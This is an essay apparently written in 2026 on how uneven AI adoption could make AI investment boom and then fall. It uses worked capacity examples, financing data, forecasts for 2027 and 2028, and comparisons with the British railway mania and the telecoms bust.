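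Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of output a year. The firm assigns five of them to redesign how it handles orders, and output falls to $9.5 million. Measured productivity drops by 5%, although the firm has also produced a better process, which isn't counted as output. The next year, all 100 people are back at their usual jobs and the new process lifts output to $11 million, so measured productivity rises by almost 16%. Both changes are partly illusory, because the firm was building a valuable asset in the first year and using it in the second.

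The effect can be large and last for decades. After adjusting for unrecorded investments that accompanied computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

*Firm Data on AI* found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity over the past three years, but that on average executives expected AI to raise it by 1.4% over the next three. This could be a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms reorganise around a new technology and rises later, but a technology that doesn't help much would also produce three years of no effect. The J-curve would be more convincing if firms were visibly putting a lot of effort into reorganisation, but most firms that use AI still confine it to a handful of functions. For many of them the dip may not have started yet, and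 it might come just as investors start asking for results.

### Why firms sometimes move together

Several things can make many firms adopt AI, or change how they use it, at the same time.

A developer's product decision can change adoption quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically whether to answer with a reasoning model. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the share of users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Reasoning models had been available for almost a year, but many people began using them only when they no longer had to pick one from a menu.

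Staged release can make adoption smoother or jerkier. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four steps between February and November, from the smallest version to the largest, so that it could watch for misuse. A gradual release like this spreads adoption out. But when a developer restricts a strong model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, demand can build up among everyone else, and a later general release may look like a sudden surge in adoption.

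Regulators can open or close a market in one day. In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless taxi rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. That October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended Cruise's permits, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. Cruise's cars had not suddenly become worse at driving, and no measure of their average capability would have predicted either the jump in the company's deployment or its reversal.

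However, regulation doesn't always keep adoption low. Health care is among the most heavily regulated industries, but its AI use is above average in the Census data. A clinic needs no special approval to draft a letter with a chatbot, so the rules probably affect how the sector uses AI more than whether it does.

Adoption can also come in bunches when firms imitate the same few competitors. Ramp's payment data may show something like this. OpenAI's share of business customers rose through most of 2025 and then levelled off, while Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026 until more businesses were paying for its products than for any other provider's in Ramp's data. Total adoption rose steadily throughout, which suggests that one supplier's sales can be jerky even when the industry's are smooth.

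### Decades or years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They treat inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting them as separate processes. Even if methods improve very quickly, they argue, people and institutions change at their own pace. Firms have to learn from experience where a product fails, which is slow when mistakes can kill people. Many predictive systems used in such areas still rely on decades-old statistical techniques.

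They are also unimpressed by how quickly people took up chatbots. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but most of them used it lightly, and trying a free website costs much less than buying a personal computer did in the 1980s. This is a fair objection to the usual comparison with the PC. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, but one might have expected it to spread faster because it is so much cheaper to start using.

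The main reply is that adopters of AI need far less new infrastructure. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, connect to a power supply that might not exist yet, and perhaps put up a new building. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, and customers can get an improved model the day the developer releases it. Suppliers build the enormously expensive data centres. Prices are also falling much faster than they did for electricity. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Stewart describes this as a faster decline than for any other transformative technology they compared.

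AI may also help companies adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Much of the work of adopting new software is connecting it to old systems, moving data, writing instructions and training staff, and current models can do a good deal of this. Dwarkesh Patel points out that a model can also read a company's files in minutes. If models keep getting better at this work, each one should be cheaper to adopt than the last.

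Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that connecting the software is rarely the slowest part of adoption. A model can write the code that links a hospital's records to a new system, but it can't accept legal responsibility when something goes wrong or persuade two departments to merge. How much this matters depends on how much of the delay is technical, which may be most of it in a small software firm but much less in a hospital or a bank.

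A rough calculation puts the current pace of AI adoption somewhere between the two positions. It compares how quickly the odds of use grow for each technology, where the odds are the share of users divided by the share of non-users. Electric motors in factories went from 5% to 50% in twenty years, so their odds grew by about 16% a year. For American firms that use AI at all, the odds have been growing by about 65% a year. But the motor figures measure the power that motors supplied, which is closer to intensity of use, so time saved is the fairer comparison for AI. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts time saved at 1.6% of working hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later, so the odds grew by about 34% a year.

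If the share of work hours spent using AI grew at that last rate from its May 2026 level of 6.3%, it would reach 50% in about nine years. It would take 18 years at the pace at which electric motors spread, and five to six at the pace of AI adoption by firms. An estimate of "decades" therefore looks too long for office work, though it may be right for parts of medicine or construction. These figures also give no reason to expect a transformation within a year or two.

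However, these figures count the hours people spend using AI, so an AI agent that works overnight on its own adds almost nothing to the total. If firms move from assistants to agents, people's hours could level off or even fall while AI does far more of the work.

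## How could uneven adoption disrupt investment in AI?

Investment in AI can fall while people use AI more every year. Companies start building data centres years before they know how much customers will use them, so how much they build depends on how fast they expect demand to grow. If demand grows more slowly than expected, they may need very little new equipment for a year or two.

### How investment falls while use rises

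Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing capacity, all of it in use, and 20% wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If demand grows by 50%, the industry needs 150 units. It has 80 left from the old stock, so it has to build 70. In general,

investment = existing capacity × (growth in demand + depreciation)

The next year, demand grows by only 15%, to 172.5 units. If builders saw the slowdown coming, they have 120 units left and build 52.5 more, so investment falls by 25% even though use rises by 15%.

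If builders instead expect demand to grow by another 50%, they build 105 units and end up with 225, almost a quarter of which stand idle. The next year, demand grows by 15% again. Builders still have 180 units after depreciation and need 198.4, so they build only about 18.

| Year | Capacity needed | Investment if builders foresee the slowdown | Investment if they expect another 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
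| 1 | 150 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 172.5 | 52.5 | 105 |
| 3 | 198.4 | 60.4 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 228.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 |

Total investment over the four years is almost the same in both cases, at 252 and 263 units. But in the second case, a chip supplier's sales to these builders would rise by half, fall by more than four-fifths, and then almost quadruple.

A milder slowdown would do little harm. If demand growth slowed from 50% to about 27%, investment would stay at 70. It would fall only if demand growth slowed further.

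Investment in short-lived equipment is also steadier than investment in, say, railway track, because owners have to replace the equipment whether or not demand grows. If only 10% of capacity wore out each year, the foreseen slowdown would cut investment by 37.5% instead of 25%. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips.

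Long construction times make larger mistakes possible. Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2026 that a data centre takes three years to build, according to the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元* (2026). Over three years, demand would grow 3.4-fold at 50% a year but only 1.5-fold at 15%. Builders who planned for 50% growth and got 15% would have more than twice the capacity they needed, though they would probably notice before then and cancel some of their chip orders.

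### How adoption could slow demand

Growth in demand can slow even if most of the economy is adopting AI faster than before. Suppose software companies use 80 of the 100 units in the example and all other firms use 20. In the first year, software companies use 55% more and other firms 30% more, which brings the total to 150. By the second year, software companies have handed over most of the work that AI can do for them, so their use grows by only 5%, while other firms use 63% more. Total demand grows by only 15%, so investment falls.

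If the other firms kept up that pace, total demand would grow faster again within a few years. Builders who had cut back in the meantime would have too little capacity.

A company deciding today how big a data centre to build has to guess which of the previous section's two projections of American adoption is right. The number of firms using AI would grow by about 30% a year between October 2027 and October 2029 if all firms eventually adopt it, but by about 15% a year if only half do.

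Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, said in its outlook for 2026 that disappointing adoption of AI could trigger a bust. It noted that investment in digital technology already made up as large a share of American GDP as it had at the peak of the dot-com boom.

Demand for computing also depends on how heavily each user relies on AI. An AI agent that works all night can use far more computing power than an employee who asks a chatbot a few questions, so demand could keep growing quickly even if no new firms adopted AI. Stewart cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once, using leading models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The lower figure is not far below the number of people who work in the United States. Nobody knows whether customers will want that many agents.

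### Spending and revenue in late 2026

In the autumn, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, by Sterling's count. Including Oracle brings the total to nearly $800 billion, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026).

That total, often treated as the amount invested in AI, leaves out private companies and most firms outside the United States. It also includes spending unrelated to AI, since the big cloud companies were already spending more than $150 billion a year before the boom. In August, Goldman Sachs corrected for these problems and estimated AI investment at $1.02 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States (卜, *8000亿资本开支不是顶？*, 2026). By November, the bank's worldwide estimate was $1.1 trillion for 2026 and $1.8 trillion for 2027 (EconoTimes, *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment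 Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027*, 2026).

The companies that sell AI models earn much less than this. Stewart put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI in October. Six leading Chinese companies together earned about $11 billion.

As a rough comparison, if assets lose a fifth of their original value each year, those bought in 2026 cost their owners about $220 billion a year. Adding the assets that Goldman expects companies to buy in 2027 brings the cost to about $580 billion a year, five times the current revenue of these eight developers.

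This calculation leaves out electricity and staff costs and any profit for the owners. But it also leaves out what AI adds to Google's and Meta's advertising or Microsoft's software sales, which may be a lot. Fivefold growth in a little over a year would be extraordinary for most industries, though Anthropic's revenue has at times grown faster.

Wachter calculates in a 2026 working paper that, for the last dollar invested in AI to just break even, productivity has to rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 in the near term. Wachter contrasts this with economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. The higher figure is the gain investors would have to expect if they were spending rationally, so it isn't independent evidence that the gain will come.

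The investment could also help the economy and still lose money for the companies that made it. Capital Economics' *How to think about AI investment* argues that this could happen because the productivity gains from cheap, plentiful AI might go mostly to the firms that use it.

### Borrowing to build

The largest companies paid for the early part of the boom from profits but now rely more on outside money. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter, according to Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026). In one week in late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares.

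JPMorgan expects AI companies to borrow $368 billion in the public investment-grade bond market in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027, according to *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. These sums are large enough to matter to the whole bond market. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) takes the comparison in its title from JPMorgan's research.

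Debt makes a fall in investment worse because repayments stay the same when revenue is lower than expected. JPMorgan found that loans cover an average of 85% of a project's cost, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通：与AI相关的债券发行预计未来数年将保持火热* (2026). If an owner borrows $850 million to build a $1 billion data centre, a 15% fall in its value wipes out the owner's stake. Lenders who fear this may refuse to fund the next project, even if it already has customers.

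JPMorgan expects loans secured on AI chips to become a large part of the market, perhaps worth trillions of dollars by the end of the decade. These loans could be especially unstable. If demand for computing slowed, the chips would earn less and lose value as collateral, so lenders would probably lend less just as borrowers needed more.

AI financing showed some signs of strain in 2026. In February, investors offered to buy nearly five times as many bonds as the big technology companies were selling, but by July they offered to buy less than twice as many (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Oracle had to pay almost as much extra interest as companies with junk ratings, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns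 could cause lenders to pull back suddenly and lead to a long bust.

However, JPMorgan suspects that the strongest companies are borrowing now to have plenty of cash in case the economy weakens and interest rates soar. If so, their spending would fall less in a credit squeeze than one would expect from their debts.

### Long contracts and suppliers who fund their customers

Long contracts can delay a fall in investment. A tenant with a multi-year lease on a data centre has to keep paying rent even if it has too few customers, so the owner can keep paying its lenders. The tenant bears the loss unless it runs out of money. In August JPMorgan identified seven new investment-grade financings for data centres, and expected four of them to fund sites that Oracle is developing with OpenAI. These four financings could therefore go bad together if OpenAI's revenue disappointed.

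Capital Economics argues that long construction times would spread out any fall, because developers have reason to finish what they have started as long as demand keeps growing (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). Finishing these projects would protect construction jobs for a while, but it could also make the later fall deeper. In the example, builders who finish all 105 units after demand has slowed need to build almost nothing the next year.

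A supplier can make swings in investment larger by funding its own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, even though no user has paid for AI. The arrangement lets the developer grow faster in good times, but if demand disappoints, the chip maker loses both the sales and much of its investment. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major user of its chips.

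A downturn would hurt Nvidia in any case. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed*, put the company's exposure to the AI build-out at 92%. Nvidia would therefore have less money to support its customers when they needed it most.

### Falling prices

Falling AI prices make demand for chips much harder to forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year, or about 47% every quarter. That is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing has fallen. If developers pass the savings on, a customer who keeps buying the same amount of the same quality soon pays them almost nothing. Revenue can grow only if customers buy far more or move to better, more expensive models. So far they have done enough of this for revenue to rise quickly.

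Suppose the whole saving came from using less computing per task. If customers then ran 20 times as many tasks as the year before, demand for computing would grow by 54%. If they ran 15 times as many, demand would grow by only 15%. An investor who correctly predicted a huge increase in use could therefore still build far too much computing capacity.

Real demand is less sensitive than this, because customers often switch to models that need more computing per task, and because cheaper chips account for part of the saving. But cheaper AI also attracts new users, and nobody can measure in advance how many.

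### Shortages of power and memory

Shortages may prevent some overbuilding. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centres will face a power shortfall of 32 gigawatts, or 34%, through 2028. The International Energy Agency expects the special memory used in AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Sterling also reports that the supplier delays mentioned in the first section held Microsoft's spending to $45.2 billion in the September quarter, below its forecast of more than $50 billion.

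The market strategist Ed Yardeni considers such limits healthy for the boom, and the example gives his view some support. If a power shortage had limited builders to investing 70 units in the year they wanted to invest 105, they would have had 190 units when they needed 172.5. They would then have invested 46 units the next year instead of 18.

Despite shortages, companies pay for chips they can't use yet, which lose value in storage without generating revenue. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia equipment before it could install it, and about $3 billion more each month, according to internal emails from August that Sterling cites. Amazon says that keeping equipment near its sites is routine. Nobody outside the company knows how long the equipment stays there.

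Shortages can also make demand look higher than it is. A customer who expects to receive only half of an order may order twice what it needs and cancel the excess when supplies improve.

Local politics could also make construction uneven. In July New York stopped construction of large new data centres for a year, the first state to do so. After the November elections, Morgan Stanley estimated that about a fifth of the American projects planned for 2028, or five gigawatts, could slip to 2029. 金融界's *美股AI板块遭抛售后迎来抄底良机？* (2026) reports that new American capacity would then fall by about 4% in 2028 and rise by about 38% in 2029. These swings would occur without any change in demand.

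### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Forecasters mostly agree that spending will rise strongly in 2027, but they disagree about 2028. Each date in this table is the month in 2026 when the forecast appeared.

| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Largest cloud companies | Up 25% | Up 6% |
| Morgan Stanley, July | Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX | About $1.2 trillion | About $1.4 trillion, up 17% |
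| Capital Economics, November | AI investment | Slower growth | Down about 10% |
| JPMorgan, November | AI-related capital expenditure | $1.4 trillion, nearly double | Quarterly spending almost flat by early in the year |
| Goldman Sachs, December | AI infrastructure | $1.34 trillion, up 56% | $2.01 trillion, up 50% |

The totals cover different things, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the dollar figures. Morgan Stanley has also given a lower figure for 2028, a 12% rise in cloud companies' spending.

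The details of Goldman's forecast make it seem less of an outlier. The bank expects companies to install 35 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2027 and 57 in 2028, according to 钛媒体's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元*. It regards only about 35 gigawatts of the 2028 total as relatively low-risk, because the rest depends on projects that nobody has started building. If those projects slipped, installations would be roughly flat from 2027 to 2028, close to what JPMorgan expects for spending.

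Forecasts made in 2026 have tended to be too low. In July, UBS expected the largest cloud companies to spend $673 billion that year, but by autumn four of them were planning to spend at least $720 billion. This is a reason to doubt UBS's low figures for later years. It is less useful for judging whether a downturn will come in 2028, because forecasts that lag behind a boom may also miss its end.

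Fundraising gives some earlier warning. Most data centres take years to build and need money in advance, so JPMorgan expects much of the money companies raise in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028. A bad year for borrowing in 2027 could therefore reduce construction in 2028 even if demand stayed strong.

Flat spending would still add a lot of capacity. If builders in the example kept investing 70 units a year, capacity would grow from 150 to 190 and then to 222. AI use could still grow rapidly if JPMorgan's forecast is right, and users might not notice any change.

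A slowdown in AI investment would affect suppliers immediately, and it might also affect the wider economy. GDP growth depends on how much investment rises from one year to the next, so AI investment's boost to growth can shrink while investment is still increasing. Michael Feroli, JPMorgan's chief US economist, thinks that boost may have peaked in 2026, as 财联社's *AI热潮今年已见顶？* (2026) reports.

Estimates of how much American growth depends on AI vary widely. Torsten Sløk of Apollo attributes 65% of American growth in 2026 to AI. Goldman expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2027, or only 0.2 when it excludes semiconductors, partly because the United States imports most of the equipment, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Capital Economics estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 points off American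 growth and do more harm in Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the hardware. It also warns that falling AI shares could make American households spend less. Businesses that lost customers might then cut their own spending, including what they pay for AI.

### The fall in Chinese AI shares

China's STAR 50 index, which consists mostly of AI and semiconductor companies, fell 40% in less than four months in the second half of 2026, wiping out about $480 billion of market value, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The chip makers MetaX and Moore Threads lost half their value. So did the robot maker Unitree, whose share offering had attracted orders from small investors for 8,000 times the shares available to them.

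The 40% fall looks less dramatic given that the index had risen about 75% between April and June, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). Together, the two moves leave the index about 5% above where it started.

Traders saw no obvious trigger for the fall in Chinese shares. They mentioned worries about demand for AI, but also high share prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) also cites expensive oil and high American bond yields, which were hurting shares around the world.

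The companies' profits seem to have risen while their share prices fell. The STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times the past year's earnings at its highest, and at about 100 times by late October. If the first figure dates from around the June peak, the ratio fell by 60% while prices fell by 40%, so earnings must have risen by about half. Investors were mostly giving up on extreme hopes for growth, but they were still paying more than three times as much for each dollar of earnings as investors in the American Nasdaq 100.

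The fall could still reduce investment. Fund managers expect it to stop many technology companies from listing their shares, which would hurt young firms that depend on new money. Larger companies can fund more of their data centres themselves, but they may be reconsidering too. Alibaba said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and Tencent began considering how to make its 2028 AI spending more efficient. These are early signs of the mechanism in the example, though neither company has reported a large cut.

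American shares fell in October as well, when companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $2 trillion of market value. The largest American companies nevertheless kept or raised their spending plans, so lower share prices don't always lead to less construction. American developers can also show investors more revenue, since Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about ten times as much from AI as the six leading Chinese companies.

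### Too much capacity or too little?

Pessimists argue that companies are spending more on AI than customers will pay for it. The developers' revenue is small compared with the cost of the new data centres, Alphabet is spending more cash than it brings in, and American workers use generative AI for only a small share of their working hours. Some of the demand for data centres comes from AI developers who are spending investors' money. If those investors stopped funding them, part of that demand would disappear.

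Optimists answer that the industry still can't build fast enough. In August Morgan Stanley found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all lacked the capacity to meet demand for AI, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026). Anthropic, one of the biggest buyers of computing power, had positive cash flow in the first half of the year, so investors' money is not paying for all of that computing power. Ma also points out that there have been many false alarms about the end of the boom.

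Both views could be right, because they partly concern different years. In the example, customers use every unit of capacity until the year demand slows, so a shortage in 2026 doesn't show that the data centres due in 2028 will have customers. Negative cash flow is also weak evidence of overbuilding, because any company that builds ahead of fast-growing demand spends money before it earns it back.

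Better evidence would come from the price of renting AI chips and from how much of the new capacity customers use once it has power. Optimists would struggle to explain a fall in rental prices while data centres were still waiting for electricity. Pessimists would have the same difficulty if new sites filled up as soon as they opened, even after the memory shortage had ended.

Borrowing costs have risen sharply for neoclouds, the smaller firms that rent out AI chips. Some could run out of affordable credit, which could force them to cut back even while their customers are asking for more capacity. Larger companies with stronger finances might then buy their equipment cheaply. In that case, total investment would fall, but most of the chips would stay in use.

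## What happened when earlier technologies were overbuilt?

Investors put far more money into British railways in the 1840s and telecoms networks in the late 1990s than customers' payments could repay. Use of both technologies kept growing through the busts that followed, while shares in the railways and in long-distance telecoms carriers fell by about two thirds. An AI bust could follow the same pattern, but it would probably leave less useful infrastructure behind, because chips lose their value much sooner than track or cable.

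### The railway boom of the 1840s

The first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and its success led to a boom in railway building later that decade. A financial panic interrupted the boom, but the lines eventually made money. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the episode as a wildly speculative mania, but one that was profitable for investors. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that this experience misled investors in the 1840s, who ignored good evidence that there would not be enough traffic for all the new lines.

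The second boom followed good harvests in 1843 and 1844. Government bonds paid around 3%, while railway dividends rose between 1843 and 1847 from 4.7% to 7.0% of the capital invested, according to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015). By the autumn of 1845 promoters had proposed an estimated 1,263 new railways. Each needed Parliament's permission, mainly so that the railway company could force landowners to sell, and Parliament approved a large proportion of those that applied.

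Share prices peaked on 8 August 1845 and had fallen by 66% by April 1850, as Campbell and Turner (2012) recount in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*. But most of the building came after the peak in shares. These figures come from Odlyzko and from Galton, in *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*, an official account of the railways in 1858:

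| Year | Miles authorised | Investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 |
| 1852 | 244 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 |
| 1856 | 322 | 9.0 | 8,707 | 22.0 |

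British railway investment in 1847 was 7.3% of GDP by Odlyzko's figures, or 6.7% by those Campbell and Turner use. The same share of American GDP today would be more than $2 trillion a year. Goldman Sachs estimates American AI investment in 2026 at $581 billion, a little under 2% of GDP.

Railway companies kept building for years after their shares collapsed. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. As they ran out of lines to finish, the number of people building railways fell by 81%, from 188,177 in May 1848 to 35,935 in June 1852, by Galton's count. Companies also gave up on many of their plans, and by the end of 1858 they had opened fewer than half of the miles that Parliament had authorised in 1846.

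The bust barely shows in the traffic figures. *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (Ville, 2004) gives 24.7 million passengers in 1842, 72.9 million in 1850, 153.5 million in 1860 and 322.2 million in 1870. Between 1847 and 1852, investment fell by 78% while revenue rose by 79%. From 1843 to 1850, passenger numbers grew by 180% but passenger receipts grew by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less.

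Railway investors lost money because the network grew faster than its revenue. Revenue per mile fell from about £2,500 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848 and did not recover until 1856. New lines also cost more than their promoters had promised. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the East Anglian Railway as an extreme example. Its promoters expected each mile to cost £8,786 and bring in £1,070 a year, 12% of the cost. Each mile actually cost £18,342 and, as late as 1855, brought in £687 a year, less than 4% of the cost, before deducting the cost of running trains.

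Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the railways' poor returns for a while but did not cause them. People often blame fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who stole from his shareholders. Campbell and Turner doubt that naive investors were responsible, because people with business or investment experience provided most of the capital.

They argue that each company expanded because its rivals were expanding. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway had the only line from London to Southampton. By 1850 a passenger could go most of the way on a competitor's trains, by a route only eight miles longer. Established companies would probably have been better off if nobody had built the extra lines, but a company that didn't build while others did would have lost traffic to them. In 1850 the companies with larger networks earned better returns than those with smaller ones, although returns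 had fallen across the industry. AI developers who fear falling behind may face a similar choice.

Britain's railways were useful, but the historian William Quinn told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that the boom left the country with a very inefficient network, which still causes problems. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

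### The telecoms boom

The telecoms boom began with a real change in demand, as the World Wide Web brought millions online in the mid-1990s. In 1996 Congress also opened American telecoms markets to more competition. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. It notes that forecasts became highly uncertain and proved highly inaccurate.

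The most influential forecast was that internet traffic would keep doubling every three months or so. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports that an industry group later traced this claim to a 1997 press release from WorldCom, which sold network capacity, and a 1998 report from the US Department of Commerce. The department had used data that ended in 1996 and came partly from WorldCom. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that traffic was doubling about once a year. That was still unprecedented, but over three years annual doubling multiplies traffic by 8, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by almost 2,000.

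Carriers built for something closer to the second figure. In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of optical fibre, and that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. It also described a shortage of the local connections that homes and businesses needed to get online. Customers therefore couldn't have used much of the long-distance capacity even if they had wanted to.

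The 5% figure probably exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench is expensive and extra strands of fibre are cheap, so a sensible carrier lays more than it needs and connects the rest later. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separated the routes that American long-distance carriers owned from those they leased or swapped with one another, and found excessive expansion only in the leases and swaps, not in physical building. That is a serious objection to the usual story of overbuilding, though even a reasonable amount of fibre can ruin owners who borrowed to pay for it and expected prices to hold up.

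Prices did not hold up. Morgan Stanley Dean Witter estimated that the price of network capacity could fall by 60% in 2001, after a similar fall the year before. If traffic doubles while its price falls by 60%, then

revenue = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the previous year's

A carrier could therefore lose a fifth of its revenue in a year when its customers sent twice as much data. Fierce competition for customers made this worse. The Richmond Fed found that carriers cut prices so far that they could not cover their running costs and repay the debts from building their networks.

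Companies that sold equipment to the carriers did even worse, as chip suppliers do in the previous section's example. Between March 2000 and September 2001, shares in long-distance carriers fell by 65% and shares in makers of communications equipment by 86%, according to the Dallas Fed. Global Crossing, which had built cables around the world, went bankrupt in 2002. WorldCom followed on 21 July with what the Associated Press called the biggest corporate bankruptcy in history. That month Michael Powell, America's chief telecoms regulator, told a Senate hearing that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 American jobs and about $2 trillion of market value in two years, and that by some estimates it owed nearly $1 trillion. But he did not expect major disruption to phone or internet services.

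Other companies bought the networks cheaply. Caslon Analytics cites an OECD estimate that, from 2000 to 2004, American companies sold foreign buyers more than $30 billion worth of international telecoms infrastructure for $4 billion. A buyer who pays 13 cents on the dollar can charge customers far less than the original owner and still make a profit.

Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* says that the fibre that seemed wildly excessive in 2001 was fully in use by 2010. This is plausible but hard to check. If each strand's capacity had stayed the same, traffic that doubled every year would have filled the empty 95% in a little over four years. But better equipment at the ends of the cables let each strand carry more data, so the fibre took longer to fill. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an online discussion among network engineers, one participant wondered how much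 of the fibre was still dark, broken or forgotten.

Customers gained more from both booms than the original investors did, which is common with new technology. Harford cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

### Perez's theory of booms and busts

The economist Carlota Perez sees this sequence as a regular part of technological change. Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions* summarises her argument that there have been five great surges of technology since the Industrial Revolution, each lasting 50 to 60 years. A surge begins with an installation period, in which speculative money pays for new infrastructure and eventually creates a bubble. After the bubble crashes, a deployment period begins, in which established businesses invest for steadier profits and the technology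 spreads through the rest of the economy. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026) adds that the crash forces governments to regulate finance and direct money towards practical uses.

The theory explains how a bust can come in the middle of a technology's spread instead of at the end. Speculators pay for infrastructure that cautious investors would not have funded, and after the crash other people can use it cheaply. The railways fit this theory fairly well. By Odlyzko's figures, British GDP, not adjusted for inflation, grew about 1% a year between 1830 and 1850 and 3.6% a year over the next decade. But historians dispute how much of the faster growth was due to railways, and harvests still had a large effect on the economy.

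Passenger numbers fit Perez's account less well. They grew by about 14% a year from 1842 to 1850 and by about 8% a year over the next two decades. Railways were already spreading quickly during the supposed installation period, and the crash did not speed up their spread. Perez could reply that deployment means a change in the whole economy, not just more train journeys. That is reasonable, but that definition makes it harder to identify when deployment began.

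It is also unclear which crash should count. Britain had railway manias in the 1830s, 1840s and 1860s. The first rewarded patient investors, but Odlyzko told Harford that the third was a disaster for them. Someone applying the theory after the panic of 1837 might have concluded that the crash was over and the safe period had begun, just before a much larger crash.

The dates are even looser for computing. Carlota Perez starts that surge in 1971, so the dot-com and telecoms crash of 2000 came about halfway through, as the theory suggests. Yet her website still describes the world as at a turning point, and lists an August 2025 article headlined "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI". The railway crash led to a boom within a few years, while this turning point has apparently lasted a quarter of a century. Because the theory allows for both, investors can't use it to predict when a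 bust will come.

The theory also doesn't settle which surge AI belongs to. If AI is the start of a sixth surge, it is in its installation period and a crash lies ahead. If it is a late part of the computing surge, the crash may have happened in 2000, and AI could spread without another one. Creative Strategies treats these as two competing scenarios.

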